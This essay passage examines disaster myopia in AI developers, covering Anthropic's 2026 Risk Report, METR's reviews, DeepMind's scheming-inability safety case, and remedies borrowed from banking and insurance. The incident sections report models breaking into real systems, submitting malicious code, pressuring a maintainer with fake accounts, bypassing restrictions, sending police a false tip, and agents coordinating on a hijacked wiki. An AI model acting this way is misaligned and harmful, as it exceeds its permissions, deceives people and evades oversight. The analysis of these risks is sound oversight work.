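Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of July 15. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Another is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects everything it does and that the company doesn't know about. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The rating therefore depends heavily on the misalignment being absent or the models being too limited to act on it effectively.

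Anthropic combines four kinds of evidence to show that its current models have no hidden misalignment: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of the models themselves. It says each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges one possible weakness, which is that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

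METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less faith in the company's safeguards and alignment training.

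They nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A company's reassuring result is weak evidence if the company would probably have reached it even if the risk were high. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high, and the company always reports "low" when the risk is low. A "low" report should reduce the reader's estimate to about 2 percent if the company would also report "low" in 10 percent of the cases where the risk is high, but only to about 18 percent if it would do so in 90 percent of them.

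A rating that depends on limited capabilities can also go out of date quickly. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims, and a 1 percent chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe before anyone stopped it. The combined risk is 0.05 percent. If a more capable successor raises the second figure to 20 percent and nothing else changes, the combined risk becomes 1 percent, twenty times as high. (These figures are invented. Neither METR nor Anthropic published such an estimate.)

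Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions before publication. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic to be an independent check, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Such ties would be more likely to make a review too lenient than too harsh, so they are a reason to discount METR's agreement that the risk was low, but not its criticisms.

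Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR then used a private version of the Risk Report and extensive unpublished data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

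Outsiders cannot check much of this second assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, because publishing the evidence could intensify the race that makes the risk worse, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

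### Could ordinary staff cause severe harm?

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The company reasoned that a model would need at least a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human to do this, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

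Six reviewers from the nonprofits Arcadia Impact and SaferAI and from City St George's, University of London, examined the argument and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. Each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company.

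The requirement for stealth rests on DeepMind's premise that staff under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, because such oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company. By this argument, a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind said it supported the premise with "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no worked examples, case studies or formal threat modelling in the paper and concluded that the premise was an intuitive analogy.

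They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, a single bad change went through a system with great reach and the ordinary controls failed to stop it, so the damage didn't require stealth.

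The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of that $1 billion. DeepMind could also reply that both cases were accidents, while its premise concerned deliberate sabotage. But controls that miss an accidental harmful change may also miss a deliberate one, so the word "cannot" is too strong. The two cases do not show how often ordinary controls fail, and DeepMind might still defend the weaker claim that they rarely do.

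This part of DeepMind's argument resembles the belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway. In both cases, people treated a long record without a disaster as proof that the existing arrangements would prevent one, and so had less reason to look for exceptions.

The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. If it was research, its gaps are weaker evidence of how the company makes decisions. DeepMind did not explain what would invalidate the safety case, even though it was working to give its models some of the abilities they had to lack for the argument to hold.

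The same reviewers praised DeepMind for making a clear claim, designing thoughtful tests and publishing them for others to use. They found the company unusually open about how its argument was structured, how much it depended on tests, and some of the ways it could be wrong. This openness also allowed outsiders to find the weak premise, because it gave them much more to criticize than a bare claim that the model was safe.

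### How do developers describe their near misses?

In 2026, developers had several actual incidents to interpret. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had gained access during testing to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic announced them on July 30.

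Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had given them access. At first, the company emphasized this mistake most. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" in a letter to Congress, and later walked the letter back. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) instead described a security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

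The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but it only partly explains what they did there. Another incident made it a less convincing excuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test in July. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted.

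Anthropic's August 31 statement also covered this incident, so the company was acknowledging alignment problems in a case it could not blame on a misconfiguration. The diagnosis was franker than the one in its letter to Congress.

In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic also found test runs that its first search had missed. These included a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search of about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models did. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

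Finding the four known incidents again is only modest evidence that the larger search was thorough. A search with a one-in-five chance of missing any given incident would still find all four about 41 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew beforehand what those four looked like.

Guttentag and Herring proposed that a firm's lack of information about its own exposures is a symptom of disaster myopia, and a break-in that went unnoticed for seven months fits that description well. Anthropic had kept the records, but it began searching them only after a competitor's disclosure, and it found the fourth incident only because an outside reviewer needed the data. The size of the later search shows how much more Anthropic could do once it took the problem seriously.

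On October 9, Anthropic reported further, less serious actions that it had found in tests and internal use. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed restrictions to reach public data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. The police had marked the message as spam, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

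Anthropic called the impact of these actions minimal, which appears to be a fair description of the damage. The false tip did little harm because the police ignored it. But as with the tanker that ran aground without leaking, the damage is only part of the evidence. The incident also showed that a model would send invented evidence to real investigators, and that Anthropic could take two months to notice.

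Anthropic's response suggests that it understood this. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that it was also improving its monitoring and planning more frequent reports on how its models behave. The drawback of the suspension is that tests without the live internet are less like the work customers want models to do. Managers who read a near miss as proof of resilience tend to take more risk afterwards, but Anthropic accepted less. It was under some outside pressure, however, as it had briefed the White House, which directed AI companies to secure their systems.

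### Do other developers look different?

There is less public information about other companies, which makes a comparison unfair to Anthropic. Anthropic has published a long account of its own weaknesses, so critics have more to quote.

OpenAI has also taken costly steps. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company paused parts of its Astra model's development after the model crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On August 18, according to X-Risk Daily, OpenAI said it would slow down developing new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI had set the cybersecurity threshold in advance and acted when a model reached it, before any disaster occurred.

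OpenAI's record on disclosure is more mixed. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before it became public in September. If so, the company had information about the danger and kept it from people who could have learned from it.

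In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Their participation shows that even close competitors can submit to the same outside review, although the pilot took place before the summer's incidents.

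Developers' risk assessments will stay hard to compare while each company chooses its own claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers do not make standardized claims about risk that others could clearly confirm or refute. They publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. A company could therefore sincerely publish a great deal and still leave it unclear whether its models are aligned.

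### A rising estimate and a looser promise

Disaster myopia predicts that a firm's estimate of danger will fall as time passes without a disaster. Anthropic's published estimates have risen. Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August it raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low", although no catastrophe had happened. A developer should worry more as its models become more capable, even in years without a disaster, so these increases are consistent with sound judgement.

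The August report also contains admissions that a company trying to reassure its customers would probably have left out. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its automated filters against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. These admissions are good evidence of candor, but also evidence that the company's controls were weaker than it had believed, which should make readers less confident in its other estimates.

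A careful board would want the kind of reason METR gives for accepting the "low" rating, because it is specific to these models, others can test it, and it stops applying once the models become capable enough. DeepMind's premise about ordinary oversight lacks these qualities, because a company could use it to dismiss almost any scenario involving its own systems.

But Anthropic has loosened its promises while raising its estimate. In February 2026 it adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it develops dangerous models. Mowshowitz quotes Calvin's criticism that the new version drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. He also argued that the actions Calvin criticized were far outweighed by safety measures that had cost Anthropic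 money over the past year, including strong biological safeguards and a delay to Mythos.

Amodei's defense is plausible, since a company that stops alone may only let its rivals take the lead. But under that reasoning, a higher estimate of the danger no longer commits Anthropic to any particular action. The company reports a growing danger and reserves the right to go ahead, which fits competition better than disaster myopia.

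## What can make a firm take its own failure scenarios seriously?

A company that reports a growing danger and carries on anyway will learn little from another report. It might slow down if a law held back its rivals too, or if carrying on cost its managers money. A board that sincerely thinks a disaster is nearly impossible needs somebody to show it what it has overlooked. Most proposed remedies address only one of these problems, and few have been properly tested.

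### Limiting the loss without agreeing on the odds

American bank supervisors responded to the foreign lending of the 1970s with what Guttentag and Herring call a "measure and confront" approach. The supervisors chose a single definition of a bank's exposure to a country, told each bank how its exposures compared with those of other banks, and checked that it had adequate systems for deciding how much to lend. They allowed large exposures but made sure the bank's directors knew about any above a set level.

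Guttentag and Herring think this helps when a bank has drifted into danger through inattention, or because the news never reached its directors. It may also restrain managers who plan to leave soon. But they doubt it can overcome the other pressures on a bank, such as competition.

American supervisors also adopted it late, after loans to foreign countries had grown very large. Between 1978 and 1981, rising interest rates nearly bankrupted the savings and loan industry, which specialized in mortgages, but its federal supervisor did not start developing a similar approach to interest-rate risk until 1984. Guttentag and Herring warn that supervisors tend to share banks' optimism in good times, because their traditional job is to assess a bank's current condition, and a heavily exposed bank can look healthy until the shock comes.

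They would therefore prefer limits on exposure, set before a shock. A bank and its supervisor can agree on a limit without agreeing on how likely the shock is. An oil spill would wipe out the coastal bank's net worth of €80 million. If the limit is that no single shock may destroy more than half of the bank's net worth, the bank must cut its hotel lending from €400 million to €200 million, even if its directors still think a spill is a 1-in-1,000 event. Somebody must still decide to set a limit for oil spills, but that is easier than agreeing on their probability.

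In practice, supervisors mostly told banks to hold more capital. If the coastal bank doubled its net worth to €160 million, a spill would destroy only half of it. But if the bank then doubled its hotel lending to €800 million, a spill would destroy all of its net worth. Banks can also raise their official capital without becoming any better able to absorb a loss, as many American banks did in 1985 by selling their headquarters buildings and recording the profit.

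Guttentag and Herring point out that a bank can control some of its exposures, such as how much it lends to Brazil. They accept the objection bankers might raise, that there are many unlikely catastrophes, such as nuclear war, for which no bank can prepare.

An AI developer could apply the same idea by limiting what a model can reach, instead of debating how likely it is to misbehave. Anthropic did this when it suspended live internet access for its internal tests. Such a limit is harder to keep when customers buy a product for its ability to act on the internet.

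### Letting officials choose the scenario

In the speech where he recounted the banker's confession about bonuses, Haldane also proposed a five-point plan. First, the authorities would devise extreme scenarios for banks, partly because officials "ought to be more immune to disaster myopia". Banks would still run their own reverse stress tests. Second, all banks would regularly test themselves against the same scenarios, so that officials could compare the results and spot a suspiciously optimistic model.

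The third point addressed the mistake of assuming that every bank could leave early. After the first results, officials would work out what would happen if all the banks carried out their planned responses at once, and the banks would run the test again. The last two points dealt with incentives. Executives would have to explain how they would respond to the results, and banks would publish those results in a standard form so that investors could judge the danger.

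Haldane weakened his first point in the same speech by saying that officials were just as likely as bankers to suffer from disaster myopia. The tests they required before the crisis relied too heavily on a calm decade. A better argument for official scenarios is that officials don't earn bonuses from lending.

Supervisors in Britain, the United States and the euro area have since adopted much of this approach. American banks' common equity, the part of their funding that absorbs losses first, rose from 4.8 percent of their assets at the end of 2006 to 8.9 percent at the end of 2024. Stress tests probably contributed to this increase, along with other new rules on capital.

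But the official tests may have become too reassuring. In 2021 the Bank of England tested Britain's major banks against a fall in global growth about seven standard deviations below the average. The banks' overall capital ratio fell by five to six percentage points, and no bank fell below the test's minimum. Yet SRISK, which uses share prices to estimate how much capital banks would lack in a market crash, suggested a shortfall of £50–60 billion.

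The banks may really have become that strong. The other explanation is that the test left out much of what makes a crisis severe. Such tests usually assume that banks can still borrow, that no large foreign bank collapses in disorder, and that every bank knows how long the recession will last. They also assume that banks will cut their dividends to save money, although the Bank of England had felt the need to restrict dividends itself during the pandemic. (SRISK is only a rough check, since bank shareholders have often misjudged crashes too.)

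Officials can also have a motive to reassure. The Bank of England supervises the banks it tests, so a bad result could raise doubts about its own work. In 2016 its test revealed weaknesses at three banks. In 2017, for the first time since the tests began in 2014, no bank needed to strengthen its capital, and the published conclusions stayed reassuring in the following years. The IMF, which doesn't supervise banks, found in October 2020 that capital ratios would fall below 8 percent at about 30 percent of the world's most important banks in its scenario. The two institutions tested different banks against different scenarios, so the contrast is weak evidence at best.

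A single scenario can also miss the current danger. The main scenario in the US Federal Reserve's 2023 stress test had interest rates falling, as they usually do in a recession, while the Fed was actually raising them quickly to fight inflation.

A government that wrote catastrophe scenarios for AI developers would not face the developers' competitive pressures, but it might have the same conflict of interest as the Bank of England. An administration that had promoted the industry would not welcome a test showing that the industry's leading companies were unsafe.

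### Imagining that the disaster has happened

A cheaper remedy is the premortem, in which a firm tells staff that their project has already failed and asks them to explain why. Advocates often claim that this makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome, and cite Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington's *Back to the Future* (1989).

Mitchell and her colleagues asked people to explain events, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. Setting the event in the past made little difference. When the event was certain, people gave longer explanations, and a larger share of their reasons described specific happenings. The researchers did not measure whether people identified the right reasons.

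This evidence modestly supports reverse stress tests, which also treat failure as certain. Staff who assume that the firm has failed may describe the path to failure more fully. But the board can't judge from a fuller description how likely that path is, so the exercise does little to help a firm that has already found its failure scenarios and dismissed them.

### Separating the writers from the estimators

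*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to imagine AI catastrophes and estimate them. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those somebody has imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who relies on the historical record counts only the first group, which for AI is nearly empty.

Under their procedure, an agency (an insurer, a nonprofit or a government body) writes a detailed account of a catastrophe. A separate group with experience in underwriting (assessing risks for insurers) then estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The group revises its estimates as real events occur. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the scenario, and starts on the next one.

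Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each catastrophe:

X(*t*) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(*t*)

Here N(*t*) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t*, and each Z is the loss from one of them. The average loss per year is the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss from each.

Suppose the underwriters consider two AI scenarios. One has a 0.2 percent chance each year of costing $50 billion, and the other a 0.05 percent chance of costing $400 billion. Their expected losses are $100 million and $200 million a year, or $300 million together. An estimate based only on past catastrophes would be zero until the first one happened.

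Keeping the two groups apart helps because neither the analyst who imagined the disaster nor the manager whose product depends on dismissing it would set the number.

Carpenter and colleagues also want scenarios to include at least one action, by a person or an AI system, that would have prevented the catastrophe. That would give a board a precaution to consider, like the watertight doors in the Fukushima case, along with the danger.

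The American government already does something similar for terrorism insurance. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, a kind of attack that had never happened. The request specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the neighborhoods downwind.

But the request was for losses, not for the probability of the attack. This precedent therefore covers only the easier half of the problem.

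The mathematical model behind *Dark Speculation* also assumes that nobody forgets a catastrophe once someone has observed or imagined it, but disaster myopia is partly a theory of how people forget. Publishing every scenario would help, but having a scenario on record does not guarantee action, since Tepco's 2008 tsunami calculation was on record too. The argument that the procedure improves estimates relies on the model, and only a trial could show whether real boards would act on the results.

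### Making managers wait for their money

Deferring bonuses, or reclaiming them after a loss, is meant to restrain managers who understand the danger but expect to leave before it arrives. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, *How do bonus cap and clawback affect risk and effort choice?* (2018). People took less risk when the rules capped their bonuses or allowed the experimenters to take them back. The effect weakened when people had to reach a performance target to earn a bonus, so such rules may work less well in an industry where each company measures itself against rivals a few months ahead or behind.

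In October 2025, British regulators roughly halved the minimum time banks must defer senior managers' bonuses, to four years. They wanted to make the country more attractive to banks.

The length matters. The manager in the earlier example, who planned to stay three years, would want to stop the dangerous activity if her extra pay and her own €1 million remained at risk for seven years. If they remained at risk for only four, the chance of a shock in that time would be about 15 percent, and she would expect to gain about €104,000 by carrying on. (This exaggerates the effect of the British change, because the rules defer only part of a banker's bonus and regulators have separate powers to reclaim money already paid.)

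Regulators tightened these rules after a crisis and relaxed them many calm years later. Disaster myopia could explain this pattern, but so could competition from other financial centers.

Deferral does little about sincere misjudgement, such as that of the bank chiefs who held on to their shares until the crash.

### Protecting people who give warnings

Staff who know about a danger may keep quiet because speaking up could end their careers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17 percent of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said their company had fired them, forced them out or changed their responsibilities.

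Paying whistleblowers seems to help. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the law often gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, but only 14 percent of those in other industries.

Warnings about a catastrophe are harder to reward than reports of fraud, because fraud leaves evidence that can prove the employee right, while a catastrophe with a 4 percent chance usually doesn't happen. The law can still protect the jobs of employees who give such warnings. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to punish employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report that the public faces a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company.

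Such protection makes it safer for employees to give warnings, but firms can still ignore them. The engineers at Thiokol and Tepco did speak up, and legal protection would not have made anyone act on what they said.

### Giving an insurer a stake in the answer

Trout argues that compulsory insurance could correct several pressures on AI developers at once, because an insurer that must pay for a disaster has a reason to look for ways it could happen. He would require only the few most advanced developers to buy it. Their policies would cover specific catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure, and pay out at least $2 billion. He would not let a developer buy the policy from its own subsidiary, which would probably share its parent's optimism.

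Trout expects few insurers to volunteer. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of that amount, but he thinks they would refuse to cover much more than $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers don't form one, he wants governments to threaten to make the insurance industry provide joint cover.

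Nuclear power is the best precedent. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Trout also notes that nearly all the prominent cases in which insurers made an industry safer involved mutuals. Members have reason to watch one another because they share the cost of an accident.

The main objection is that nobody can price the risk. Trout discusses Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff's version, which draws on insurers' difficulties in judging individual companies' exposure to cyberattacks. He concedes that AI is a hard case but replies that an insurer could base its premium on rough signs of risk, such as the scale of a developer's operations, and could refuse cover to a developer that lacked certain safeguards.

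The second part of this reply is stronger. A premium of 8 percent on a $400 million policy would be $32 million a year, less than 1 percent of what OpenAI reportedly spent on research and development in 2024. A developer could pay that and change nothing, but it could not ignore a list of required safeguards if the law barred it from operating without cover.

Trout's own case studies suggest that insurers can suffer from disaster myopia themselves. They have done fairly well with dangers they had thought about, such as nuclear accidents and deaths in a pandemic, but the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic caught them unprepared. After the 2001 attacks, affordable terrorism cover disappeared until the government intervened.

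A mutual would add the risk of underpricing, since its owners would be the same companies that are racing one another. Trout would require it to maintain a high financial strength rating, which should make underpricing harder. Its losses would also stop at the policy's limit, so it would have no more financial reason to prevent a $2 trillion disaster than a $2 billion one. Trout thinks this matters little, because he doubts that a higher limit would make insurers or developers take much more care.

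### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

Audits address a different problem, which is that a firm judging its own safety can soften or leave out bad news. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine AI developers as whole organizations, including how they make decisions and use models internally. Auditors would see confidential records and interview staff, and their conclusions would expire once the conditions they were based on changed.

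Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second level, which gives auditors deeper access, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the researchers say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Some of the co-authors work for organizations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more audits.

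The United States has taken a step in this direction. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House announced the dates on December 3, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same day.

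It is too early to know whether this will work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord as "police yourselves". Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the more specific criticism that the accord does not define who may audit a developer, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards to audit them, or keep the worst dangers outside the audit's scope. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and could benefit from stricter standards, but the gaps she describes are real.

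The developer hires the auditor under this arrangement, and if it can choose among auditors, it can shop for a good result. Suppose a developer has a serious weakness that any one auditor has a 70 percent chance of finding and reporting. With one auditor, it has a 30 percent chance of a clean report. If it could privately commission three independent reviews and publish only the best, that chance would rise to about 66 percent, even if every auditor were honest.

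Brundage and colleagues propose making auditors disclose their financial ties, standardizing audit contracts to prevent this kind of shopping, and requiring people to wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also call for a body to oversee auditors, like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies, and for new ways of paying auditors. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, from which a regulator would pay the auditors it assigned.

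Even a perfect audit would not make a developer stop, because the auditor could confirm that the developer had described a growing danger accurately and broken none of its own rules by going ahead.

### Before a board discards a scenario

The four steps below draw on the evidence and arguments above, but nobody has tested them as a set. A written record of a danger can hurt a firm in court, though probably less if the record also shows which other precautions the firm chose.

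1. **State the evidence.** The board writes down its estimate of the probability and a reason that applies to this scenario in particular. For the coastal bank, a distant shipping lane would count, but forty good years would not.

2. **Add up the discarded paths.** The board keeps a list of every scenario it has dismissed, estimates their combined probability, and allows for causes that nobody has listed. It then asks whether one precaution, such as holding more capital or restricting what a model can reach, would help with many of them.

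3. **Name who gains from the dismissal.** The record shows whose bonus, budget or product launch depends on calling the scenario implausible. Somebody who gains nothing from the answer makes a separate estimate, and the board sees both.

4. **Fix what would reverse the decision.** The board names the events that would reopen the question, such as a tanker running aground or a model passing a particular test of its abilities. It also names the person who will watch for them and the precaution that will follow. The dismissal expires after a year unless the board renews it.
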